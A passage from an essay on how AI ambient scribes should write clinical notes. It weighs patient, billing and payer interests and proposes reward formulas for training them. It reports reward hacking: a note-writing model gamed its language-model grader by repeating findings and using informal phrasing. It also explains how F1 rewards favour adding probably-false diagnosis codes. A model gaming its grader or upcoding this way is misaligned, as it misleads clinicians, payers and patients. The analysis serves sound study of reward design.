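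Ignoring the request also harms clinical care. When Lawrence and colleagues asked patients how a recording would affect what they told a doctor, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. A widow who finds something she said in confidence on the patient portal will probably say less next time, and what she withholds can't be recorded.

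Leaving things out of notes is also common. Topaz and colleagues describe earlier work on home care in which nurses never documented about half of the patient problems they had talked about. A doctor who typed her own notes could honour the widow's request by leaving the sentence out, but with a scribe she has to notice it and delete it.

Asking the woman what she objects to might settle the matter. Perhaps she doesn't want her daughter, who helps her with the portal, to read about her drinking. A third draft could then say only "alcohol discussed, review at next visit". Suppose it scores *D* = 0.8 for usefulness to the next doctor and *P* = 0.7 for acceptability to the patient. Under the earlier formula its reward is 0.7 + 0.1*w*, against 0.4 + 0.5*w* for the draft that describes the drinking and 0.8 − 0.2*w* for the one that omits it. The third draft has the highest reward for every weight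 *w* between 1/3 and 3/4, so two people who disagreed sharply about how much the doctor's side should count could both choose it. But the model can only aim for this draft if somebody finds out what she objects to, and the microphone may never record that conversation.

A hurried doctor might record the missed tablets as "noncompliant with medication", which is true in a narrow sense but makes the patient sound careless. The more detailed "skips doses because of cost" serves her better because it could lead the next doctor to prescribe a cheaper drug. She might be embarrassed to have money troubles in her record, but a vaguer phrase that makes her sound careless is hardly kinder.

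Researchers call wording like "noncompliant" stigmatising language when it may lead the next reader to think less of the patient. Patients notice how their doctors describe them. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, analysed comments that patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala attached to their notes. One patient was upset at being described as indecisive and as having an unrealistic view of how they were feeling, and others complained of misgendering. Most respondents to the Swedish national survey had not taken offence at anything in their records, so the problem affects a minority, though it may fall mostly on people with psychiatric or addiction histories. A model trained on finished notes will learn these phrases too, but it also has a transcript in which the woman explains about the cost. A developer who cared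 about the difference could reward drafts that keep her reason.

### Consent to the recording

A patient whose doctor uses an ambient scribe also has to decide whether to let software record the visit. In the English pilot, Cresswell and colleagues found that clinicians typically asked for explicit consent before switching it on. Whether patients agree depends a good deal on how much they are told first. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 81.6% consented after a brief description of the tool, but 55.3% did once the description covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. The respondents were paid volunteers with an average age of 37, so the exact percentages may not hold for patients in general, but a drop of 26 points among the same people is large.

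California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anybody records it. In November 2025, patient Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that used Abridge's scribe. According to the complaint, as de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Sharp recorded patients without telling them, and the software automatically added statements to their charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo says he found out by reading the note from his July appointment. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp told de Marco that it could not comment on pending litigation.

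In September 2026, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) still described these as allegations, not findings of liability. Other patients have brought similar cases. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) lists a second California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, that also alleges false statements of consent, and EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covers one against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. EMARKETER points out that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for obtaining consent. If the Sharp allegations are true, the language model may not have invented the statement of consent. It could have come from a fixed line in a template, which would appear whether or not the doctor had used the script.

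A false consent line would protect the hospital, but it would harm the patient and be useless to the next doctor. Garfinkel thought clinic staff kept files from which they could later assemble an account of proper treatment. By adding a false consent line, the software would have written part of that account before anyone asked for it.

Saucedo could see the sentence, but proving it wrong may be difficult because a patient can't necessarily get the recording. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that in August 2026 a trial judge in Washington State ruled that a woman had no right under the state's medical records law to the scribe's audio of her telehealth visit. The judge treated the audio as material for an "administrative purpose", which the law exempts. The American Medical Association had backed the clinic, arguing that a recording is like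 dictation or handwritten jottings and that only the final note carries the physician's judgement. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but where they follow it, a patient who disputes a note will have only her memory as evidence against a document her doctor signed.

### Scoring a note by its patient

Suppose a developer wanted to train a scribe on patients' judgements. After reading the signed note, each patient could answer a few questions about what happens next, and the share she gets right is *U*. She could rate how fairly the note describes her and the visit, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives *F*. And she could report errors, with *E* as the number that a second person confirms. A simple reward would be

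*R* = *aU* + *bF* − *cE*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive weights.

The draft that describes the drinking and the one that leaves it out score the same on the questions about next steps. The woman won't report the omission as an error, because she asked for it, so *E* is zero for both. *F* is higher for the draft that respects her request, so that draft scores higher whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. With the earlier formula, the developer could change the result by changing *w*, but here the developer would have to add a term for what the next doctor needs to make the model mention the drinking.

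Patients would also report errors unevenly. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 25.6% of readers with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with a high school education or less. If the two groups' notes were equally flawed, a reward based on reports would give errors in the first group's notes about twice as much weight. Readers who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake. Speech recognition may make the most mistakes with these patients, and the model would get the least correction on their notes.

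There would also be very little data. The comment function that Hagström and colleagues studied is close to a natural experiment in asking patients what they think of their notes. From 2015 to 2021, patients in Uppsala could attach comments of up to 500 characters to a note and let staff see them. In a region of about 400,000 people, 659 patients left 1,655 usable comments. Use might have been higher if patients hadn't had to switch the function on at every login, and if the region had advertised it more. The content is also a problem, because only 42.6% of the comments were about what was in the note. About a third (35.7%) concerned perceived inaccuracies, such as a note that named the wrong foot, and many of the rest were symptom updates or requests. Just 2% were positive, so a developer would learn almost nothing about what patients like, though a fair amount about what annoys them. Patients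 who mentioned mental health care made up 11% of the commenters but wrote 30% of the comments.

Clinicians' edits, by contrast, arrive with every signed note and apply directly to the draft. A patient reads the signed version, perhaps days later, and may be objecting to a sentence the doctor added. To use her comment, the vendor has to trace it back to the draft, which requires her data. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 59.2% didn't want their data shared with the scribe's vendor at all. Training on patient data also carries legal risk. A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products without proper consent from parents, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

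### When a patient wants a true fact removed

Critics of the view that the note should serve the patient worry more about patients' motives than about data. A patient who wants a new opioid prescription has a reason to object to a line about past misuse, even though it may keep her safe. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* acknowledges that some of the errors patients report may be disagreements with the doctor.

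The same paper replies that the errors patients call very serious have usually turned out to matter clinically. The Uppsala comments also suggest that attempts to clean up a record are uncommon. Requests made up 21.5% of the comments, and that figure includes requests for medication, test results and a call back as well as requests to change or remove text. Some patients who asked for text to be removed presumably did so because it was false.

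A better reply is that a note can serve a patient without obeying her. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, already works roughly this way. A patient can ask for an amendment, the provider can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, and the patient can then have a statement of disagreement added. A reward could make the same distinction. Confirmed errors would count against a draft, while a patient's wishes about true facts would affect their wording and level of detail. Under that rule, the opioid history stays in, and the widow's drinking probably does too, in the shorter form.

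The drawback of this answer is that somebody other than the patient decides which facts her care requires, and in practice that will be her doctor. This brings the view closer to the clinician's than its supporters might like. The view still differs in that the doctor would need a reason for keeping the line, and would have to explain it to her before she found the line on the portal.

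## The view that the note should support full payment for the care given

Hospitals, coders and scribe vendors complain that clinicians treat conditions they never write down. Payers don't pay for care that isn't documented, so these groups want the note to list everything the clinician dealt with, in enough detail for a coder to bill for it.

Shiv Rao, a cardiologist who runs the scribe company Abridge, says in MedCity News' *How One Health System Drove Revenue Gains with Ambient Listening* (2025) that American doctors get compensated for "the care that you document that you deliver". *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity* (Dashevsky, 2026), by a hospital physician, gives the example of a patient with a chronic cough, slightly low sodium and a recent change of diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed salt and water. The doctor manages all three problems but may formally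 code only one. Jane Wey, a cancer surgeon who uses Abridge's scribe, says in the company's customer material that the scribe records secondary diagnoses she discussed with the patient but wouldn't necessarily have charted herself.

Forgetting is only one cause of undercoding. Analysts at Trilliant Health, a healthcare data company, suggest in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that some doctors undercode because they fear the False Claims Act, the federal law against billing the government falsely. A doctor who isn't sure that a visit qualifies for level 4 can bill level 3 without being questioned about it later.

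Undercoding can also make a hospital's results look worse than they are. Suppose two hospitals each lose 5 of every 100 pneumonia patients, but one often leaves heart failure out of its records. Its patients look healthier on paper, so the same death rate looks worse. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a professional body for hospital finance staff, similarly says that accurate diagnoses matter for analysing outcomes and for contracts that tie payment to results. Dai and colleagues add that reliably recorded conditions may get treated earlier, though they consider it unresolved whether better coding leads to better care.

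### Are the patients sicker?

Hospitals also argue that their codes show more severe illness because their patients are more severely ill. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which lobbies for US hospitals, made this case in its August 2026 *Fact Sheet*. The AHA says that the population is ageing, that chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and liver disease are becoming more common, and that simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the harder cases. The coding rules have also changed. Dashevsky cites the 2021 revision for office visits, which put more weight on medical decision-making and total time, so that more visits legitimately qualify for a higher level. The AHA calls the claim that AI tools have increased coding intensity unsubstantiated, and it accuses insurers of exaggerating their own members' illnesses.

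The move to outpatient care can substantially raise a hospital's average recorded severity. A hospital with 50 simple stays at a payment weight of 0.8 and 50 complex stays at 1.6 has an average weight of 1.2. If 20 of the simple cases move to a clinic, the average for the remaining 80 stays is 1.3. Recorded severity has risen by about 8%, although no patient is sicker and no coder has changed anything.

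The AHA's main figure can't separate these explanations from fuller coding. The AHA reports that hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, and describes the index as a measure of how sick patients are. But the index averages the payment weights for a hospital's diagnosis-related groups, which depend on the diagnoses coders enter. It would rise if patients became sicker or if hospitals recorded the same illnesses more fully. The AHA also attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses over those years to sicker, more complex patients, but the fact sheet doesn't explain how it separated that share from the rest.

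Ageing and chronic disease affect hospitals whether or not they use AI tools, so a better test is whether billing rises faster where clinicians adopt an AI scribe than at similar places where they don't. Independent researchers have tried to measure this.

### The people who look for missing diagnoses

Hospitals were paying staff to find undocumented conditions long before they had scribes. This work is called clinical documentation integrity, or clinical documentation improvement (CDI). A specialist reads the record of a stay and looks for conditions that the tests and treatment point to but nobody has named. For example, a pneumonia patient's blood tests may show the kidneys failing, and the nurses may have given extra fluids, while the doctors' notes mention only pneumonia. The specialist sends the doctor a query asking what the results represent. If the doctor answers that the patient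 had an acute kidney injury and adds it to the record, the hospital may receive a higher payment for the stay.

*Improving healthcare value*, a paper on billing for addiction care in hospitals, reports that in a 2016 national survey, reimbursement rose by $1.5 million at 90% of hospitals with structured CDI programmes. It also recommends periodic audits to check that the new diagnoses are accurate rather than upcoded.

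To examine what the specialists add, *Measuring case severity* compared a severity score based on the problems patients had at admission with one based on everything coded by discharge. The second score was notably higher on average for patients whose records specialists had reviewed or queried, but the two scores were similar for other patients. This fits the idea that specialists find real illness that doctors failed to write down, but the specialists had also picked patients who were sicker to begin with. Such patients are more likely to develop new problems in hospital, so some of the difference would probably exist without any queries.

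Scribe vendors want to do this work during the visit. Abridge complains in its sales material that ordinary CDI queries arrive days later, when the doctor has moved on and the details have faded. Its software suggests diagnosis codes in real time and calculates the visit level automatically. A related product lists possible conditions before the visit, then shows during the conversation whether the "MEAT" criteria for each one have come up, meaning whether the clinician has monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition. Abridge says that the clinician confirms each condition and that the software never changes existing documentation.

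Earlier prompts could make notes more accurate, because the doctor still remembers the visit and may still have the patient in the room to ask. But unlike a query sent three days later, a prompt during the visit can change what happens in the visit as well as what the note says. A doctor who sees that one criterion is missing can meet it by saying "we'll keep an eye on your kidneys". The transcript wouldn't show whether the doctor said this as part of good care or to support the claim.

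The doctor may also have less say over the bill than the signature suggests. Dashevsky writes that physicians sign the note but often never see the codes that go out on the claim.

### What vendors and their customers claim

The figures behind this view come mostly from companies that sell scribes and health systems that have bought them. A widely repeated set comes from Riverside Health in Virginia. Abridge's *Riverside Health Addresses Clinician Burnout and Sees 11% wRVU Increase* (2025) reports that work relative value units rose by 11% and that diagnoses per visit in Medicare's hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), the groups that count towards risk adjustment, rose by 14%. Abridge says it got the numbers from Riverside and did not verify them independently.

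Riverside based its analysis on 65 of the 200 clinicians using the scribe, choosing those who had used it longest. The share of new patients billed at level 5, the highest visit level, rose from 8% to 13%. Among returning patients, the share at level 4 rose by four percentage points and the share at level 5 by one. Early adopters may differ from their colleagues, and the account mentions no comparison group.

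Those shifts look too small to produce an 11% rise. In Medicare's 2025 schedule, a returning patient's visit was worth 1.30 work units at level 3, 1.92 at level 4 and 2.80 at level 5. If all the extra level 4 and level 5 visits would otherwise have been level 3, the change adds about 0.04 units per visit, or 2% to 3%. A similar calculation for new patients gives roughly 2% to 4%. The rest presumably came from other changes, such as more visits or procedures. Abridge doesn't say whether the 11% is per visit. Sharp HealthCare, the San Diego system Saucedo is suing, reported a smaller gain of 3.5% to 6% per visit with the same scribe, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge*.

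A 2024 study at Texas Oncology, which Dai and colleagues cite, found that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. People with cancer are often being treated for several conditions, so the increase could plausibly reflect diagnoses that earlier notes left out. But a count of diagnoses can't show whether the additional ones were accurate, or whether anybody paid more because of them.

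*Ambience Healthcare Launches “Chart Awareness” to Automate Coding and Clinical Summaries* (Pennic, 2026) reports the boldest claim, that Ambience's scribe brings in over $13,000 in additional revenue per clinician per year. The company attributes the figure to third-party evaluations. Dashevsky estimates that billing a visit one level higher brings in $10 to $40 more. If the whole gain came from visit levels, each clinician would have to bill between 325 and 1,300 visits a year one level higher, which is a lot but not impossible for a busy clinic.

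Vendors say such gains correct years of poor documentation, while insurers say the gains make care more expensive (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Revenue figures alone can't settle that argument.

### Rewarding agreement with expert coders

A developer could train a model to maximise revenue by scoring each draft on what a payer would pay for it. This would fit the view poorly, because its supporters want payment for care that the clinician actually gave. Like the billing term in the earlier example, this reward would favour unsupported diagnoses unless the developer penalised rejected codes. With that penalty, the model would learn which codes auditors are likely to catch.

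The more defensible reward is agreement with experts. Suppose that experts choose *e* codes for a visit, the model proposes *m*, and *h* codes are on both lists. Precision is *h*/*m*, the share of the model's codes that the experts also chose. Recall is *h*/*e*, the share of the experts' codes that the model found. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) uses a balance of the two, called the F1 score, as the reward for each answer:

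F1 = 2*h*/(*m* + *e*)

For the invented visit, the experts might choose three codes: type 2 diabetes, an abnormal kidney test, and tablets missed because of cost. A model that proposes only the first two scores 4/5, or 0.8. A model that proposes diabetes with chronic kidney disease, chronic kidney disease, and the missed tablets scores 2/6, or 0.33, because only the last code matches. If the expert labels are good, this reward penalises upcoding as well as undercoding.

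Ambience trained a model this way using reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that OpenAI is now winding down. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the model produces several answers to the same case, a program called a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The developer chooses the grader and so specifies the reward. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*, Ambience's head of engineering, Brendan Fortuner, says the company's grader simply checked whether the codes matched exactly and calculated F1.

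The task was to listen to a visit, use relevant information from the patient's record, and recommend codes from the roughly 70,000 in ICD-10, the standard list of diagnoses. According to OpenAI's *Libraries*, a collection of guides for developers, o3-mini scored 0.39 before training and 0.57 after it on a test set of several hundred visits, while physicians scored 0.45. Ambience Healthcare (2025) says that at least four expert clinicians agreed on the correct codes for each visit and that 18 board-certified physicians made up the comparison group. It describes the result as a 27% improvement over physicians, which is the model's 0.12 lead divided by their score of 0.45.

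The training improved the model's coding, but a score of 0.57 still leaves many disagreements with the experts. Fortuner says experts who coded the same visits separately agreed with one another at an F1 of about 0.80 to 0.85, which he treats as the practical ceiling. The model was also compared with physicians, but in a hospital professional coders usually correct physicians' choices before the claim goes out. Both accounts come from interested parties, since OpenAI's startup fund is an investor in Ambience.

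F1 falls when a doctor leaves out a correct code and also when a doctor adds or picks a wrong one, so the physicians' low score doesn't prove that undercoding is widespread. Fortuner himself puts the annual cost of unsubstantiated or incorrect diagnosis codes at about $20 billion, which suggests that many errors are overcoding.

F1 also has a less obvious weakness. A model that is still wrong about many of its codes can earn a higher reward by proposing diagnoses that are probably false. Suppose a model has proposed two codes, one of which is on the experts' list, and could add a third, such as chronic kidney disease. If the experts listed two codes and the third isn't one of them, adding it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4. If the third is also on their list, making that list three codes long, adding it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.67. Adding the code therefore raises the score on average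 whenever it has more than about a 27% chance of being right.

A developer can fix this by penalizing an extra code more than a missing one. Fortuner says his team used plain F1, without treating the two errors separately. In the same interview, Ben Shahshahani, Cleveland Clinic's chief AI officer, warns that adding incorrect diagnoses has serious legal consequences. That would be a good reason to penalize them more heavily.

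It is still harder for a model to cheat when it is scored on matching codes than when its prose is graded. Ambience tried to train a model to write the physical examination section of the note, using another language model as the grader. The model first raised its score by stating the same finding in several ways. After the team penalised repetition, it began using phrases such as "Grandpa's heart sounds good", because the grader was checking clinical content and not style. The team eventually made style a quarter of the score.

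### When "diabetes with chronic kidney disease" is true

The skipped tablets are the strongest case for this view. The US version of ICD-10 has a code for patients who take less medication than prescribed because of financial hardship. The woman said she was doing this, and a hurried doctor might well leave it uncoded. The drinking is a harder case, because she said only that she has been drinking more since her husband died, which doesn't establish an alcohol use disorder. Rewarding the model for capturing every problem discussed would also push it to include the drinking, against her wishes.

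Coding "type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease" would bring a Medicare Advantage plan a higher payment than coding diabetes and an abnormal test, but here it would be upcoding because the record has only one eGFR of 55 and no second result to support the diagnosis. If the record also contained a result of 54 from four months earlier, the diagnosis would be justified and leaving it out would be undercoding, even if the doctor had said exactly the same things. The diagnosis could also be valid even though the doctor started no treatment. In a dispute over anaemia after childbirth, Stack argued that a diagnosis can be valid without a transfusion, since doctors manage many cases by observation or with iron. Mild kidney disease may likewise need only monitoring at first.

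A grader that reads only the note can't tell whether the patient's test results support the diagnosis. Two patients' notes might both say "type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease, continue to monitor", although one patient has had two low results four months apart and the other has had only one. The grader receives the same words and code for both, so it has to give them the same score, however capable it is. If the model being trained also writes the note, it can earn a higher score by stating the diagnosis more confidently. Ambience describes its product as a "coding-aware" scribe that identifies the codes first and then uses them to write the note. A note written in that order will tend to agree with its codes whether or not they are right.

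Labels based on the visit are better than labels based on the note, because the note, as Fortuner points out, leaves out much of the transcript. But even a perfect transcript of this visit wouldn't show how well the woman's kidneys were working three months ago.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in clinical decision-making. A grader that scores only the final decision can reward a model for reaching the right answer while skipping the checks it would need to stay right when the case changes. Here, a model that writes "chronic kidney disease" after every low eGFR would agree with the experts about patients whose low results go back years, but it would be wrong about this patient.

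To catch the error, the grader needs her dated test results and the three-month rule. Some scribes already have access to such results. Pennic reports that Ambience's newer software reads past tests and notes, adds trends to the draft, and uses the patient's history to support complex billing codes. The same software could detect the lack of a second eGFR and leave the diagnosis out of the draft, provided the developer also rewards it for omitting codes that the record doesn't support.

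## The view that the note should let the payer check the bill

The missing second eGFR also matters to whoever pays for the diagnosis. An insurer wasn't at the visit, and the claim shows only the codes the doctor or hospital chose. The insurer has to read the note to find out whether the patient had the condition and needed the service. People who hold this view, mostly insurers and officials who run public programmes, want a note that lets a sceptical outsider check each charge.

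Supporters of this view argue that the money ultimately comes from patients and taxpayers. In BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* (2026), J. B. Sobel, a doctor and vice president at the company, points out that insurance spreads costs across members. If coding gets more intense and care doesn't, members pay the difference through premiums and their own bills, and taxpayers pay it in public programmes. Insurers already expect AI scribes to raise costs. The consulting firm PwC bases its cost forecast for 2027 on input from actuaries at 27 health plans, and nearly 70% of them put AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers, according to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). But PwC attributes more of the expected rise to labour, supplies and greater use of care.

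The argument works even if every added diagnosis is true. Suppose a complication adds $5,000 to the payment for a hospital stay because, when the payer set the price, doctors recorded it only in patients who needed $5,000 of extra care. A scribe then starts recording mild cases that need $500 of extra care, two for every severe one. The average extra cost falls to $2,000, but the payer keeps paying $5,000 per case until somebody recalculates the price. Members are then paying for care that nobody received, even though the hospital has broken no rule.

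### Two tests of a diagnosis

Payers use two main tests. The first, clinical validity, is whether the patient meets accepted medical criteria for the coded diagnosis. A coder may accept "chronic kidney disease" because the doctor wrote it, while a validity reviewer looks for abnormal results at least three months apart. A program could do some of these checks by comparing a code with a number in the same record. For example, in the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleges that the insurer Aetna submitted codes for morbid obesity for members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with that diagnosis.

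The other test looks for "discordant care", in which coded severity rises but treatment doesn't change. Gale (2026), in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*, takes the term from a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association brief whose main example is anaemia after childbirth. Sobel sees the same pattern nationally in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He writes that more patients are billed with the sepsis code, but many of them didn't get the treatment sepsis would call for and often had shorter stays.

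Checking whether a diagnosis is valid and checking whether it matches the treatment can give opposite answers. A patient with two low eGFR results four months apart has a valid diagnosis, but it looks discordant if the patient gets no treatment. If a doctor prescribes a kidney drug after one low result, the treatment matches the diagnosis, but the diagnosis isn't valid. The coding guidelines support Stack's point about anaemia. Keisha Downes, a billing executive at the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health, notes in Gale's article that a condition can count even if it needed only evaluation, diagnostic tests or extra monitoring.

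Discordance is therefore more useful for choosing which records to review than for deciding which diagnoses to reject. A hospital that starts recording real but mild cases will show the same pattern of rising codes and flat treatment as one that starts inventing cases. Someone has to check the patients' results to tell them apart.

A Medicare Advantage rule falls between the two tests. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* explains that the record of a face-to-face visit must support the diagnosis, and that in outpatient care the condition must have "required or affected patient care, treatment, or management at the visit". Monitoring can plausibly count as management, but a condition the patient really has doesn't qualify if nobody dealt with it that day.

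### Lowering the code without reading the note

Reading notes is slow, and the best-known payer programmes begin without reading them. On 1 October 2025, Cigna, a large US insurer, started lowering some level 4 and level 5 visits by one level. The AMA (2025), in a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy, quotes it as allowing this when the "encounter criteria on the claim" don't support the billed level. A claim contains codes, not the note. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna told the regulator that it changed codes based only on its internal assessment and paid the lower price. Dai and colleagues describe the policy as exempting visits whose documentation clearly supports the higher level, but doctors had to appeal before Cigna would consider that documentation.

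Cigna says it targets doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers. *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025) reports Cigna's estimate that the policy would leave more than 97% of providers unaffected. Doctors can ask to leave the programme after appealing five decisions if the appeals show that they billed correctly at least 80% of the time, which means winning at least four. This is a crude way to identify doctors who bill correctly. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, a doctor whose high codes were right only 70% of the time would have about a 53% chance of winning at least four of five randomly chosen appeals, and doctors can choose their strongest cases. An honest doctor with unusually sick patients might have to go through five appeals to leave, and when the policy began, Cigna accepted the paperwork only by fax.

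Aetna Better Health, which runs plans for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has used similar methods. In Kentucky, a contractor's coders have reviewed claims from selected providers since July 2025, using the claim and the billing histories of the patient and the provider. Aetna Better Health of Kentucky's *Evaluation and Management (E&M) Program* describes these edits as "not clinical" and invites providers to send the relevant part of the record if they appeal. Aetna Better Health of New Jersey's *New Policy Updates* (2025) set a maximum visit level for each diagnosis code from March 2026, and the plan lowers anything above it. When a claim lists several diagnoses, the highest maximum applies. A doctor can therefore raise the maximum for the whole visit by adding a diagnosis with a higher one, and payers accuse scribes of encouraging doctors to add diagnoses.

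Insurers use AI for this work, though what they have described publicly mostly concerns billing patterns. Tong (2025), in *These states are pushing back against insurer ‘downcoding’*, reports that Cigna and Aetna say they use AI and other technology to find providers who habitually overbill. Gale adds that payers use AI to automate audits and issue denials. None of the Cigna or Aetna policies above describes a language model reading notes.

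To check a bill, a payer could give a language model the note, the claim and the rules for visit levels, and ask which passages support the code. But the model would compare the claim with the note, not with the visit, so a fabricated examination would pass as easily as a real one.

### What happened to the policies

Several states have since tried to make insurers look at the record before they cut a payment. In March 2026, Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatically lowering codes in the state. According to Becker's *Maryland fines Cigna $80K, demands halt to automatic downcoding*, Cigna responded that its policy affected only about 1% of physicians in its network and that it would continue limited reviews within Maryland law. In April, the Maryland Insurance Administration reminded all insurers in *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) that they may dispute a code and ask for records,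 but may not lower the code on their own assessment.

Cigna paused the policy in California after the state's medical association questioned whether it was legal, as Cantrell (2025) notes in *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*. A California bill would have required insurers to review the relevant clinical information before downcoding, but CalMatters' *AB 2431* (2026) lists it as held in committee since May.

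Indiana went further in July 2026, when its law began barring insurers from downcoding a claim using only an automated tool, without reviewing the patient's medical record, according to Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026). The engrossed version of the bill, the Indiana General Assembly's *HB 1271* (2026), also barred providers from using an automated tool to submit claims without a person's review. Illinois signed its own law in July, but its requirements don't apply until 2028, according to HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026).

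Outside these states, downcoding is still spreading. *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* (Hardy, 2026) reports that several payers have announced automatic policies in the past year. Aetna's New Jersey plan, however, has added a programme that involves reading notes. Aetna Better Health of New Jersey's *Waste and Error* says that since 30 September 2026 the plan has requested records for some claims and temporarily denied payment while it reviews them.

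Hardy says a practice loses $15 to $75 when an insurer lowers the billing level of a visit, and that many practices don't appeal because an appeal often costs more than the difference. If an appeal takes $50 of staff time and the cut was $30, the practice loses money by appealing even if it wins. If it doesn't appeal, the insurer keeps the $30 whether or not the cut was correct. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that an insurer's cuts are accurate.

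### When insurers want more diagnoses

Some insurers have read notes much more closely when extra diagnoses would raise their own income. A Medicare Advantage plan gets more money for members who look sicker, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, tracks how much this costs. The AHA cites a MedPAC presentation by Hammond, Johnson and Serna (2025), *The Medicare Advantage program*, for an estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to plans.

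The newest estimate attributes less to coding. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Healthcare Dive reports that 11 percentage points come from favourable selection, meaning that members need less care than their risk scores predict, and 4 points from coding intensity. Without either, plans would cost slightly less than traditional Medicare. The 4 points for coding would be about $22 billion.

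Insurers think even that is too high. Rebecca Buck (2026) of the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, writes in *MedPAC* that an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the coding difference at 1.5% to 2%. On the same spending, that would still be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year. None of these figures measures fraud, since MedPAC acknowledges that it often can't separate the causes of higher coding.

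The accusations in three recent cases are more specific. Aetna's settlement, announced in March 2026, covers the obesity codes and an older programme in which Aetna paid coders to review members' charts. According to the government, Aetna used the reviews to claim payment for diagnoses it had missed, but didn't withdraw earlier diagnoses that the same reviews did not support. If that is true, Aetna had the information to correct its bills in both directions but made only the corrections that brought in money. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

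Kaiser Permanente, which combines health plans with medical groups, settled for $556 million in January 2026, also without a finding of liability. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for unclaimed diagnoses, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later. It also alleged that Kaiser tied bonuses to targets for added diagnoses. In its complaint, the government counted about half a million additions worth roughly $1 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. Kaiser responded that other major plans had faced similar scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026). A late addition at least leaves a dated record. If a scribe suggested the same diagnosis during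 the visit, it would appear in the original note and look like the doctor's own idea.

In May 2026, Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare for at least $100 million. *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the insurer moved members into a better-paid category by reporting conditions, such as depression, for which the members had no diagnosis or treatment. The state is in effect using the discordance test against an insurer. The suit concerns nurses' assessments for a Medicaid plan for older people, not doctors' notes in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare called the suit "meritless" in a statement to GBH (2026).

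The AHA accuses plans of wanting "it both ways" by counting members as sick when Medicare sets the plans' income and as healthy when claims arrive. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, told Tong that downcoding affects only a small number of doctors who bill differently from their peers, which doesn't answer the AHA's accusation.

Insurers could better answer the charge by pointing out that a visit level depends on what the doctor dealt with that day, while a risk score depends on the patient's conditions. A member with kidney disease can have a simple visit for a sore throat. But under Medicare's rule, the plan can't count the kidney disease from that visit unless it affected care during it, and a doctor who dealt with both problems has a better case for a higher level. A plan that used one note to claim the diagnosis and to lower the visit level would have trouble defending both decisions.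 The charge undermines the idea that an insurer can represent the people who pay premiums and taxes, though it doesn't show that hospitals' codes are right.

### Rewarding what a payer can verify

The simplest reward for this view penalises diagnoses without matching treatment:

*R* = *Q* − λ*n*

where *Q* is the draft's quality on some other measure, *n* is the number of such diagnoses, and λ is the penalty for each one.

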